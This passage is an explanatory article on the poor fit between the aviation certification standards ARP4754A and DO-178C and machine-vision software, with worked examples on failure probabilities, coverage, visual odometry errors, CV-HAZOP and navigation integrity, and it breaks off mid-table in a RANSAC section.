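# Why ARP4754A and DO-178C fit poorly with machine vision in civil aircraft

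## What the two documents require and how aircraft vision systems work

Makers of civil aircraft usually follow two guidance documents, ARP4754A and DO-178C, to show regulators that an aircraft's systems and software are safe enough to certify. SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued ARP4754A in December 2010 for the development of whole aircraft and their systems, such as braking or flight control. RTCA, a US standards organisation for aviation, issued DO-178C a year later for the software inside those systems. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes equivalent texts as ED-79A and ED-12C. Under both documents, engineers write down what a system must do, break that into more detailed requirements, turn the most detailed ones into code, and check each stage against the one above it.

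Machine vision is software that draws information from camera images. On an aircraft it could find the runway during an approach, read signs beside a taxiway, or work out the aircraft's position where satellite navigation is unavailable. Much of this software learns from example images or searches, frame by frame, for the position that best fits the image, rather than getting its behaviour from rules that an engineer wrote.

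### Legal standing

Neither ARP4754A nor DO-178C is law. For large aeroplanes in the United States, the binding rules are in part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, where section 25.1309 sets the general safety rule for equipment and systems. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), introduced that section's current wording in a final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The FAA also publishes advisory circulars that describe ways of complying. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) covers section 25.1309, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) recognises ARP4754A, and *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C. In each circular, the FAA offers one acceptable means of compliance and allows others. An applicant who chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects,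 including meeting every objective for the software's level.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same approach. Under its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), an alternative must meet the relevant requirements, give an equivalent level of software safety, and win the agency's approval for the particular product. The FAA (2011) likewise accepted that an alternative might replace all or part of DO-178B, the previous edition. A maker of vision software can therefore propose an alternative, but it has to argue equivalence from scratch, while a competitor with conventional software can show that it meets each objective on an existing list.

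SAE replaced ARP4754A with ARP4754B on 20 December 2023, and EUROCAE published the European equivalent, ED-79B, as *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) the same day. In its non-binding memorandum *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), EASA names ED-79B as the standard it now recognises but accepts earlier versions for existing products. In February 2026, the FAA still listed its 2011 circular, which cites revision A, as active. According to *ARP4754B Explained*, a guide from Jama Software, which sells requirements tools, the FAA's 2026 issues lists for transport aeroplanes show that the agency treats the 2011 circular as covering the required aspects of revision B. SAE added non-binding explanations in its *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) in June 2026.

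Most of the ARP4754A process carries over unchanged into revision B. Qian, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative analysis and implementation recommendations for ARP4754B and ARP4754A*, count 29 objectives at the highest assurance level, down from 34 in revision A, and note that the detailed method for assigning levels has moved to ARP4761A, a companion document on safety assessment. Two of the changes they describe affect perception. First, the committee replaced "unintended function" with "unintended behavior", which suits cameras better because a runway detector that draws its box around a motorway is performing its only function wrongly, rather than performing a hidden extra one. Second, at the two highest levels, tracing and engineering review are no longer enough for requirements that set performance, tolerances or dynamic behaviour, and the developer must plan a further method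 of showing that these requirements are correct and complete. Nearly all requirements for camera-based positioning ("within two metres, in these conditions, this often") are of this kind.

### From aircraft function to assurance level

Work under ARP4754A begins with functions, meaning intended behaviour regardless of implementation. For each function, a team carries out a functional hazard assessment, asking what would happen if the function were lost or acted wrongly in each phase of flight, in both good and bad conditions. Each answer is a failure condition, such as "the brakes do not respond after landing" or "the brakes apply themselves during take-off". These two have different effects and may belong to different severity classes.

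The class determines the tolerable probability. The table lists the probability ranges from the FAA's 2024 circular and the assurance level normally assigned to each class.

| Class | Effect, in brief | Allowed probability per flight hour | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
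| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | E |

The level required for a given class of failure condition can vary with the type of aircraft. For some small vertical take-off aircraft, EASA accepts level B or C for functions that contribute to a catastrophic condition.

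These probabilities are averages over the working life of every aircraft of a type. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A failure condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour would be expected to occur 0.09 times across the fleet, and one at 10⁻⁷ would be expected nine times. This agrees with the FAA's verbal definitions, under which a catastrophic condition is not anticipated in the life of the type and a hazardous one may occur a few times.

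The numbers support engineering judgement but do not replace it. Whatever the calculated probability, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. *Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics* (Boniol, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2020), a study from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, describes a stricter scheme. It requires that a function whose loss would be catastrophic be lost only after at least three failures, and one whose loss would be hazardous only after at least two. The FAA circular does not specify these counts.

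Engineers next design the architecture by splitting the function into parts, then run a preliminary system safety assessment, which checks on paper whether the design can meet the safety targets. If each of two independent channels has a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in a one-hour flight, the chance that both fail is 10⁻¹⁰, well within the catastrophic target. This multiplication is valid only if no single cause can disable both channels, so much of the analysts' work is looking for common causes, such as a shared power supply. If the design falls short, the designers add redundancy and the analysts repeat the assessment.

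Once the architecture is settled, the safety team assigns an assurance level to each function and then to each item, which is a bounded piece of hardware or software. The applicant records the levels and the reasons for them in the certification plan, which needs the FAA's agreement. The levels determine how much rigor is required in validation, which checks that the requirements are correct and complete, and in verification, which checks that what the engineers built meets them. A final system safety assessment of the finished design confirms that the assumptions of the preliminary assessment still hold.

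EASA regards tracing between requirements in both directions as always necessary, including at level C. Some requirements have no parent to trace to, because designers introduce them when a chosen solution needs them. The memorandum follows ED-79B in calling these derived requirements, which add behaviour or characteristics beyond anything specified at a higher level. Someone at the higher level then has to judge whether the addition is safe.

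### Why software has a level and no failure rate

The probability targets apply to failure conditions. Because pumps wear and fleets keep records, engineers can estimate how often a hydraulic pump seizes and use that rate to calculate the probability of a failure condition. A software mistake has no comparable rate. It is in the program from delivery, has no effect until a particular input arrives, and then causes the same fault every time that input recurs. Every copy of the program contains the mistake, so a second computer running the same program gives no protection against it.

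The FAA distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended. An error can be a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors may cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures.

Testing is not a practical way to show that a program's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a program failed at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that it would run for T hours without failing would be e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹, a tester would need to run it for about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure. According to the FAA, exhaustive testing of complex, integrated systems may also be impossible because nobody can determine all the states a system can reach, or impractical because of the number of tests.

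Regulators therefore accept development assurance in its place, meaning planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. DASA, Australia's defence aviation safety authority, says the assigned level determines the processes that give enough rigour to limit the likelihood of development errors. Nobody converts level A into a probability. The 10⁻⁹ shown beside level A in some tables, such as one from Rapita Systems, a seller of software-testing tools, applies to the catastrophic condition to which the software could contribute. Development assurance depends on someone being able to state the correct behaviour fully enough for a reviewer or tester to recognise a departure from it.

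### From requirement to object code

DO-178C lists objectives, suggests activities that would meet them, and describes the evidence a developer should keep. Boniol and colleagues divide development into four stages. First, the developer uses the system requirements allocated to software to write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. Second, the developer uses these to produce a software architecture and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from directly. The third stage produces the source code, and the fourth produces the executable object code, the machine instructions that run on the aircraft's computer.

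Traceability means documented links between neighbouring stages, in both directions. Following the links down from requirements to code shows whether any requirement has been forgotten, and following them back up shows whether any code was added without a reason. Each stage must also comply with the one above it, which needs a separate check because two linked statements can contradict each other. Reviewers check compliance between requirements and code by reading and analysis. Testers check the object code by running it with normal and abnormal inputs and comparing the results with the requirements.

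Testers derive their tests from the requirements. Afterwards they measure structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that those tests exercised, and the criterion tightens with the level:

- Statement coverage, the criterion for level C, demands that every statement in the code run at least once.
- Decision coverage, which level B adds, demands that every logical decision come out both true and false.
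- Modified condition/decision coverage, which level A adds, demands evidence that each single condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

A gap in coverage can mean a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there. High-criticality software must also be deterministic, giving one response to each input, and respond within a bounded time.

Rapita Systems counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. The two that apply only at level A are modified condition/decision coverage and a check on any object code the compiler adds that has no counterpart in the source. Level C drops decision coverage and a few reviews. The largest reduction is at level D, where the developer still writes high-level requirements, traces them to the system requirements and tests the object code against them, but no longer needs low-level requirements,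 source code reviews or structural coverage. The FAA also leaves the source code and design description of level D software out of the type design data, the records that define the approved product. The step from C to D matters more than any other for a component whose inner workings are hard to explain.

DO-178C also has supplements for model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proofs about programs), but none covers machine learning. In *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), an SAE International committee examined whether machine learning is compatible with existing standards. Authorities and standards bodies have since been drafting their own guidance.

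### A landing-gear warning, traced from end to end

A conventional requirement might be, for example, that the aircraft must warn the pilots if they are about to land with the wheels up.

| Stage | Content | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement SYS-1 | The aircraft shall warn the crew when it is below 500 feet with flaps in the landing position and gear not locked down. | Aircraft function "warn of unsafe landing configuration" |
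| High-level requirement HLR-1 | The software shall turn the warning on when radio height is below 500 feet, flaps are in the landing position and the gear-locked signal is absent, and off otherwise. | SYS-1 |
| High-level requirement HLR-2 | If the radio altimeter marks its reading invalid, the software shall use a height of zero. | None (derived) |
| Low-level requirement LLR-1 | If `height_valid` is false, set `height` to 0 before computing the warning. | HLR-2 |
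| Low-level requirement LLR-2 | Set `warning` to (`height` below 500) AND `flap_landing` AND NOT `gear_locked`. | HLR-1 |
| Code, line 1 | `if (!height_valid) height = 0;` | LLR-1 |
| Code, line 2 | `warning = (height < 500) && flap_landing && !gear_locked;` | LLR-2 |

HLR-2 has no parent. A software engineer decided that with a broken altimeter a false warning is better than none, and the safety team has to agree, because the choice could mean a nuisance alarm at cruising height. (With the flaps up, line 2 keeps the warning off, so here they probably would agree.)

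Five tests follow from the two high-level requirements.

| Test | Radio height | Flaps | Gear | Expected warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 ft | Landing | Not locked | On |
| 2 | 500 ft | Landing | Not locked | Off |
| 3 | 499 ft | Up | Not locked | Off |
| 4 | 499 ft | Landing | Locked | Off |
| 5 | 2,000 ft, marked invalid | Landing | Not locked | On |

Test 5 alone gives full statement coverage, since it runs both lines, including the assignment inside the first. Tests 2 and 5 together give decision coverage because the validity check and the warning each come out both true and false. Tests 2 to 5 are enough for modified condition/decision coverage. Tests 2, 3 and 4 each differ from test 5 in exactly one of the conditions in line 2, and that difference switches the warning off. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, and the criterion requires four of them.

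Test 1 does not increase any of these coverage measures, but the requirement still calls for it because no other test shows the warning coming on with a working altimeter. Coverage shows how thoroughly the tests have exercised the code, but it does not show whether they are the right tests. It does help find stray code. If a programmer had added an instruction to silence the warning above 250 knots, and the tests all ran at approach speed, the measurement would show that the instruction never ran. The developer would then have to find a requirement for it or delete it.

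The example is straightforward because height, flap position and gear lock each reach the computer as a named signal, so the requirement and the code can use the same quantities. A camera supplies hundreds of thousands of brightness values per image, and no single value represents a runway.

### Two kinds of vision component

Boniol and colleagues use the example of a navigation system for drones, cars or automated taxiing, with two cameras mounted side by side. A neural network interprets the scene, and a visual odometer uses geometry to estimate the vehicle's motion. A third component matches the recognised objects to a map and combines the results into a position. The first two components represent the two kinds of software at issue, learned and optimisation-based.

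A network that finds a runway might take as input a grey image of 640 by 480 pixels, which is 307,200 numbers. It outputs five numbers, four that place a rectangle around the runway and one that is a confidence score. It computes these through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. A network can have millions of weights, and no engineer chooses them.

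A training program does that. People first mark the runway in thousands of images. Write xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for the rectangle that a person drew on it, and f(xᵢ; w) for the rectangle that the network gives with weights w. The training program looks for weights that make the total error

Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

small, where L is a measure of how far apart two rectangles are. It calculates in which direction a small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes the change, and repeats this many thousands of times. For the aircraft applications at issue here the developers then freeze the weights, so that in flight the computer only carries out the multiplications and additions. The code for that arithmetic is short and general. With a different file of weights, the same lines could find lorries.

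The visual odometer involves no training of this sort. Boniol and colleagues describe one that ONERA built in 2013, named eVO. The software picks out small distinctive details in the left image, such as the corner of a painted marking, and looks for the same details in the right image. The shift between the two gives the distance. For cameras a distance B apart, with focal length f measured in pixels, a shift of d pixels puts the detail at a depth of

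Z = fB / d.

With f = 800, B = 0.5 metres and d = 8, the detail is 50 metres away. The software stores it as a landmark with a three-dimensional position, and rebuilds this small map of landmarks about once a second.

As the vehicle moves, the software follows the landmarks through the left camera's images and works out, 20 times a second, where the camera must now be. Take a landmark 50 metres ahead and 5 metres to the right. It appears 800 × 5 / 50 = 80 pixels right of the image centre. In a later image it appears at 100 pixels. The camera may have moved 10 metres forward, since 800 × 5 / 40 = 100. It may equally have slid 1.25 metres to the left, since 800 × 6.25 / 50 = 100. One landmark cannot settle the matter. With dozens of them at different depths and angles, usually only one motion fits them all well, and the solver searches for it. In symbols, it looks for the rotation R and shift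 t that minimise

Σᵢ ‖ uᵢ − π(R Xᵢ + t) ‖²,

where Xᵢ is the stored position of landmark i, uᵢ is the place where it appears in the new image, and π is the formula that projects a point in space onto the image. No direct formula gives the answer in general, so the solver starts from a guess, works out a correction that should reduce the sum, and repeats until the corrections become negligible. It also reports a covariance, an estimate of how far off the answer may be, which the rest of the navigation system uses to decide how much weight the camera deserves beside its other sensors.

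An engineer can write down every step of that procedure, which nobody can do for the network's weights. The answer still depends on whether the landmarks stood still and whether the software matched the right details to each other. Either component can therefore give a wrong answer even when the camera and computer work properly and the code has no bugs. Boniol and colleagues call the situations in which this happens algorithm-associated hazards.

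## Finding position on a taxiway by camera: what counts as a failure

Boniol and colleagues apply the ARP4754A safety process to one use of their two-camera navigation system, autonomous taxiing. The component that calculates the position receives the results of the odometer and the network, along with data from other sensors such as satellite navigation. In the early steps, as with brakes or flaps, engineers can name the dangerous outcome, classify it and derive a numerical target for each component, but they get stuck when they try to list the possible causes of that outcome.

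### From a wrong position to a target for each component

The most dangerous outcome is that "the function provides a wrong position without the error being detected". The aircraft could then hit another vehicle or people on the taxiway. If the system flags the position as doubtful, the aircraft can stop. Boniol and colleagues class the undetected error as hazardous because it can cause serious injuries, so its probability must stay below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

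That classification is debatable. The FAA asks applicants to consider ground crew as well as people on board, and it defines "multiple fatalities" as two or more. If a safety team thought a collision could kill two mechanics, it would have to classify the condition as catastrophic. The target would then be 10⁻⁹, and the design could not allow any single failure to cause the collision.

When a failure condition is confined to one phase of flight, such as taxiing, the FAA applies the limit per flight. An applicant cannot lower the risk figure by averaging it over the cruise. A target of 10⁻⁷ therefore means no more than one undetected wrong position in ten million flights, even though taxiing takes only a few minutes of each.

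Boniol and colleagues then suppose that the preliminary safety assessment assigns three objectives to the odometer and the network. Each must give an undetected wrong output less than once in 10⁴ flight hours, no common failure may cause undetected errors in both, and developers must build both to level B. If the two components err independently, the chance of undetected errors in both during the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, a tenth of the target.

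The article contradicts itself on how many failures the design must survive. Its general scheme accepts that two failures together may defeat a hazardous function, but its taxiing example requires that "no double failure" lead to the wrong position, so the design would have to survive any two failures. The example's numbers fit the general scheme better, since they are based on the danger arising from simultaneous errors in the odometer and the network. The US rule requires neither, since it sets only the probability limit for hazardous conditions. The example is coherent if "no double failure" is read as "no single failure", which is a design choice that goes beyond the regulation.

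Multiplying the two error probabilities is accurate enough here only if the errors are almost entirely independent. If a share β of the odometer's undetected errors arises in situations that also produce an undetected error in the network, the chance of both is roughly β × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁸. This stays below 10⁻⁷ only if β is below 0.0009, so fewer than one in a thousand of the odometer's undetected errors may have a cause in common with the network's.

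Both components use images from the left camera, which makes that hard to achieve. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Its examples of common causes include events outside the aircraft and the failure of a sensor that supplies several systems. Low sun shining into the left lens is an outside event that can affect both components through their shared camera. If the condition were catastrophic, sharing the camera could rule out the design before anyone calculated a probability.

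### A wrong answer with nothing broken

An undetected error in the odometer is a wrong position with a covariance that is too small, so the rest of the system relies on it. In the network, it is a high confidence score for something that is not there. A cracked lens or a failing memory chip might cause either error, and the safety assessment would include the failure rate of that part. A programming mistake might also cause either, and the level B process is meant to find such mistakes. Algorithm-associated hazards produce the same wrong outputs without a hardware failure or a programming mistake.

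Suppose the aircraft is stopped at a junction while an airliner crosses in front of it from left to right at 5 metres per second, filling most of the image. Most of the odometer's landmarks are on the airliner. They shift together across the image, as they would if they were fixed and the camera were moving left. The solver therefore estimates that the camera is moving left, which fits most of the landmarks almost perfectly. The few that disagree are on the taxiway, and the software may discard them as bad matches. After two seconds the estimated position is 10 metres out, but the covariance is small because the fit is good. Boniol and colleagues compare this kind of error to a passenger's feeling of moving backwards when the train on the next track departs.

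They list several other sources of trouble for the odometer:

- Plain surfaces offer few details to follow, and repeating patterns offer details that are easy to confuse.
- Water, glass and mirrors show contrasts that change with the point of view.
- Rain, snow, haze and smoke weaken the useful contrasts.
- A quick move from a bright area to a dark one can leave the camera with the wrong exposure, and fast turns blur the image or take many landmarks out of view at once.

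Many of these produce signs that the software can monitor, such as a sharp drop in the number of landmarks. The passing airliner is worse because it supplies plenty of good landmarks.

Such an event does not fit easily into the FAA's definitions. A failure condition must have at least one failure or error among its causes, and external events are circumstances to take into account. The airliner is an external event, and every part of the camera system is still working as designed. An authority could reasonably call the odometer's weakness a development error and leave it to the level B process. However, engineers already know about this weakness and cannot correct it as they would a wrong sign in a formula. They can make the error rarer or add a check that catches it, such as a comparison with wheel speed. Some errors will still go undetected, and the level B process provides no figure for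 their rate.

Section 25.1309 also requires equipment to function properly in the conditions for which the aircraft is approved, which the FAA says include precipitation and turbulence. The FAA expects a functional hazard assessment to consider a system's normal response to unusual external factors. A camera facing into the sun is therefore within the scope of the rule. Calculating the probability of a vision error is harder, because the FAA intends its probability figures only for hazards that are "statistically controllable", and a vision error qualifies only if someone can find out how often it happens.

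### A rate that belongs to the weather and the algorithm together

A pump has a failure rate that engineers can carry, with some correction, from one aircraft to another. The rate of algorithm-associated errors has two ingredients. Let q be the share of taxiing time that an aircraft spends in some condition c, such as low sun, and let r be the rate at which a particular algorithm produces undetected errors in that condition. The overall rate is the sum over all conditions:

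R = Σ_c q_c × r_c.

This example uses invented numbers and considers only low sun. Algorithm A makes an undetected error once in 1,000 hours of low sun, and algorithm B once in 100. Aircraft taxi into low sun 2 per cent of the time at one airport and 10 per cent of the time at another further north.

| | Low sun 2% of the time | Low sun 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 10⁻⁴ per hour |
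| Algorithm B | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour | 10⁻³ per hour |

The budget for each component is less than 10⁻⁴ per hour. Only algorithm A at the southern airport meets it, and failures under other conditions still have to be counted against the same budget. The camera and computer could be identical in all four cases, with the same hardware failure rates, and both algorithms could have passed every level B objective. An engineer could not learn of the fifty-fold difference between the best case and the worst from the hardware failure rates or the assurance level.

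Even the list of conditions depends on the algorithm. A visual odometer may confuse one taxiway light with an identical light next to it, while a network that looks for signs is unaffected. A weather service can supply q for fog or rain, but nobody can tell which details of a scene need a q without knowing what the software responds to.

An applicant may not be able to use q. The FAA usually expects a probability of 1 for a condition in which the aircraft is designed to operate, such as landing in very low visibility. It publishes a list of lower probabilities that applicants may use for some conditions, and it will consider others if statistically valid data support them. If it insisted on 1 for low sun, algorithm A would exceed its budget tenfold at both airports. The FAA also warns that applicants who combine the probability of a condition with that of a system failure should account for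 any dependence between them. With these hazards the dependence is total, because the condition produces the error.

### CV-HAZOP, a checklist of visual hazards

Boniol and colleagues conclude that safety analysts must widen the notion of failure to include algorithm-associated hazards. Analysts would then have to identify all such hazards for a given system and work out how each algorithm responds to them. The most systematic aid they discuss for identifying these hazards is a checklist that Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues published in *CV-HAZOP* (2015).

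HAZOP, short for hazard and operability analysis, comes from the chemical industry. Analysts divide a plant into parts, list the quantities that describe each part, and combine every quantity with a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For "flow" in a pipe, "reverse" prompts them to ask what would happen if the liquid ran backwards. This makes them consider deviations they would otherwise miss.

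Zendel and colleagues replaced the plant with a general model of how information travels from a scene to a vision program. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, meets objects, and reaches the camera's optics and electronics, which turn it into data for the algorithm. The model has seven locations, counting interactions between objects as one, described by 52 parameters. The team combined each parameter with 17 guide words, seven of them standard and the rest about space and time, which gave 884 combinations. At least three team members covered each location and then compared their interpretations. Some combinations yielded more than one interpretation, and the final list had 947 entries. In a short account of the project, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger say the work took nine experts one year.

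A typical entry combines the intensity of a light source with the word "more", meaning that the light is stronger than expected and objects are overexposed. Another combines the positions of objects with "spatial periodic", meaning that the objects form a regular row and the program confuses one with another. In a third, a reflecting surface is closer to the camera than expected, and the program mistakes the mirrored scene for a real one. All three could happen on a wet apron at night.

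The team used the list to judge three collections of test images for stereo vision, which the odometer uses to estimate depth. Six experts went through the 947 entries, kept 289 as relevant, rejected 552 as inapplicable, and could not decide on 106 from the images alone. They then looked for at least one example of each relevant hazard in each collection.

| Collection | Content | Image pairs | Relevant hazards found, of 289 |
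|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | Indoor scenes | 26 | 34 (12%) |
| Middlebury 2014 | Indoor scenes | 23 | 57 (20%) |
| KITTI | Road scenes | 194 | 76 (26%) |

Researchers routinely ranked stereo programs on these three image collections, and the best collection contained about a quarter of the relevant hazards. All three lacked many effects of the medium, the sensor and several light sources acting together. A good score on such images is therefore weak evidence that a program will work at an airport in the rain.

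Zendel and colleagues also checked whether the hazards affected accuracy. They outlined the affected areas in the images, ran six stereo algorithms, and counted the points where the computed shift between the two images was wrong by more than two pixels. For every algorithm on every collection, the share of wrong points was higher inside the outlines than in the whole image, by factors from 1.05 to 2.23. Randomly placed boxes of similar size gave about the same result as the whole image, so the size of the outlined areas does not explain the difference.

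The KITTI results were erratic because reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces also affected the laser scanner that supplied the true distances. True distances were available for only 37 per cent of the outlined area. This matters for measuring r, because engineers need a reference instrument that still works in difficult conditions to measure how often a camera is wrong in them.

The checklist has other limits. Boniol and colleagues point out that it does not fully describe how a scene changes over time, or what surrounds a vision program inside a moving vehicle. The stereo trial ignored the history of images, but the passing airliner causes trouble only because it moves. The list also depends on what its compilers could imagine. They did not consider it final, and by the time of Zendel's thesis, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, it had grown to more than 1,000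 entries. Most importantly, it provides candidates for c in the sum above but no values for q or r, so a team could test all 289 hazards and still not know whether its odometer met 10⁻⁴ per hour.

### Satellite navigation and automatic landing

Aviation already certifies functions whose accuracy depends on their surroundings. A satellite receiver can give a wrong position even when no part has failed, because the upper atmosphere delays the signals or a nearby building reflects them. An automatic landing system has to cope with unpredictable gusts. Authorities accept both, so dependence on the weather does not by itself rule out certifying a camera.

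For satellite navigation, the answer was to make the error statistical and put a limit on it. Zhu, Meurer and Günther (2022), in *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, a review from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), explain the scheme and ask whether cameras could use it. The application sets an alert limit, the largest error it can tolerate. The receiver continually calculates a protection level, a cautious bound on its own error. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system must warn the user within a set time. The danger that remains is an error beyond the alert limit while the protection level is still within it, and its probability must not exceed the permitted integrity risk:

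P(error > alert limit and protection level ≤ alert limit) ≤ permitted integrity risk.

This states the taxiing hazard more exactly than Boniol and colleagues do, since they never say how many metres of error make a position "wrong". Zhu and colleagues give an alert limit of at most 10 metres and an integrity risk of at most 10⁻⁷ for Category I landings, which have a decision height of 200 feet or more. For Categories II and III, which allow landings in lower visibility, the maximum risk is 10⁻⁹.

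In the simplest case, errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a risk of 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a protection level of about 5.33σ. If σ is 1.5 metres, the protection level is 8 metres and the aircraft may use the position. If σ is 2 metres, the protection level is 10.7 metres and the system must give a warning. Suppose σ is usually 1.5 metres, but once in 10,000 uses the software locks onto the wrong object and the estimated position is 12 metres off. The protection level is still 8 metres, but the true risk is 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the permitted value. Raising the protection level to cover the 12-metre error would keep it above the alert limit, so the system would never be available. The method therefore depends on an accurate description of rare, large errors.

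Satellite engineers can produce that description because they control much of the problem. The exact structure of each satellite's signal is known in advance. Ground stations at surveyed positions can compare measured distances with true ones day after day, and the resulting error records apply to many receivers. The scheme works best under an open sky. Zhu and colleagues note that satellite navigation performs much worse in cities, where tall buildings block and reflect signals.

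Makers of automatic landing systems rely on a similar advantage. They simulate very large numbers of landings with winds, turbulence and guidance errors drawn from agreed distributions, and use flight tests to confirm the simulation. A few quantities describe the wind, and it pushes on an aircraft the same way whichever autopilot is flying. A greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels cannot be described so briefly. Zendel and colleagues calculate that about 10^739,811 different images of that size are possible. A simulator of airport scenes would have to be accurate in whatever details a particular algorithm uses, and those may change with the next version of the software.

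Zhu and colleagues find the same obstacle in the error models. A camera records whatever light reaches it, and little is known in advance about the scene. The error in locating a corner in an image depends on the brightness around that corner, so each measurement may need its own error distribution. A model that suits one corner-finding method may not suit another. Many of the errors are biases, which repeat each time the software processes the same scene and therefore do not average out. Sometimes more than half of the measurements are biased.

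That last point undermines a common safeguard. Satellite receivers can compare redundant measurements and reject any that disagrees with the rest, which works when most of them are right. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a data set in which 60 per cent of the measurements share the same large bias. A check that rejects the minority would then reject the good measurements, as the odometer does when the airliner crosses in front of it.

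Zhu and colleagues describe a model that uses local brightness to predict the error in locating chessboard-like corners, and a method for estimating the risk of matching a feature to the wrong landmark. Most such methods deal with only one source of error. The review found no tool that could guarantee the integrity of positions that a neural network computes directly from images. More recently, DLR's *Multi-sensor Navigation and Integrity for UAVs* proposed an analytical test of whether a position solver has found the best possible fit, since a wrong answer can fit nearly as well as the right one. The test would not help with the airliner, where the wrong motion is the best fit to most of the landmarks.

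Satellites and landing beams transmit signals that engineers designed for navigation. The success with chessboard corners suggests that an airport might bring a taxiing system closer to the satellite case by painting targets of known shape at surveyed positions. An applicant could then measure the errors for those targets in each kind of light. Glare and passing aircraft would still hide the targets at times, but a missing target is easier to detect than a false landmark. However, the aircraft could then find its position by camera only at airports that had painted the targets.

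## A visual odometer: optimisation, random sampling and determinism

A reviewer can follow every step of eVO, ONERA's stereo odometer, but the program breaks a rule that Boniol and colleagues find in DO-178C, which is that the same input must always produce the same response. eVO picks landmarks at random, so two runs on the same images can give different positions. A programmer can make the runs agree fairly easily, but the position may still be wrong.

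### From two images to a position

Sanfourche, Vittori and Le Besnerais (2013), in *eVO*, describe a program they built for a small quadcopter with two cameras 28 centimetres apart. The program tracks 250 to 350 corners and similar details at a time. It divides the image into 48 regions and takes the best few details from each, so that one richly textured building doesn't supply them all.

The team tried two corner detectors, FAST and Shi-Tomasi. Edward Rosten and Tom Drummond published FAST in their 2006 paper "Machine learning for high-speed corner detection". They used training images to find a quick order for comparing pixels, and the result is a fixed set of comparisons in ordinary code. This is the only part of eVO that involves machine learning, and a developer could remove it. Shi-Tomasi gave almost the same accuracy but took about 18 milliseconds longer on each image for which the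 program rebuilt its map.

For each detail in the left image, eVO searches for a match along a single line of the right image, since the known positions of the cameras rule out every other place. It searches a shrunken copy first, which cuts the number of candidates from 220 to 68, and it drops ambiguous matches. eVO calculates depth from the shift between the two images, so small matching errors matter. In the earlier example a shift of 8 pixels meant 50 metres, but 7 would mean 57 metres and 9 would mean 44. eVO never corrects a landmark's position after storing it. More elaborate programs refine the map from several viewpoints, but the team left that step out to save computing time.

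The program rebuilds its map when the share of landmarks it can still follow falls below 80 per cent, so the interval between rebuilds, usually about a second, varies with the scene and the speed. In the 2013 trials, it rebuilt the map on 27 per cent of the images from a 70-metre drone flight and 80 per cent of the images from the KITTI road recordings.

In March 2013, eVO ranked first on the KITTI odometry benchmark, with an average drift of 1.93 per cent of the distance travelled. That is about 2 metres for every 100 metres of taxiing. The drift accumulates, so the rest of the navigation system has to correct the odometer regularly using a map or satellite positioning.

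### How many random draws are enough

There are always some bad landmarks among those tracked, because the program matched the wrong details or the object moved. A least-squares solver squares each error, so a few very large ones can greatly distort the answer. Some methods give large errors less weight, but Boniol and colleagues say these methods fail when a high proportion of the landmarks are bad.

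eVO therefore uses RANSAC, short for random sample consensus, which Martin Fischler and Robert Bolles introduced in 1981. The program picks three landmarks at random and works out the camera positions from which those three would appear where they do. It then counts how many other landmarks agree with each position. After many draws it keeps the position with the most support, and the least-squares solver refines it using only the landmarks that agree. Three hundred landmarks form about 4.5 million different triplets, far too many to try in the 50 milliseconds between images.

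Let w be the share of good landmarks and s the number in each draw. The chance that a draw contains only good landmarks is about wˢ, so the chance that N draws all fail is (1 − wˢ)ᴺ. If p is the desired chance of at least one clean draw, the number of draws needed is

N = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − wˢ).

With s = 3 and w = 0.5, one draw in eight is clean on average. For p = 0.99 the formula gives 34.5, so the program needs 35 draws.

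A 99 per cent chance of drawing a clean sample is poor for an aircraft. At 20 images a second the program processes 72,000 images an hour, and with 35 draws per image it would fail to draw a clean sample in about 670 of them. If such failures were allowed to use the odometer's whole budget of 10⁻⁴ undetected errors per hour from the taxiing example, the chance of failure would have to be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per image.

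| Share of good landmarks | Draws for a 99% chance per image | Draws for 10⁻⁴ misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
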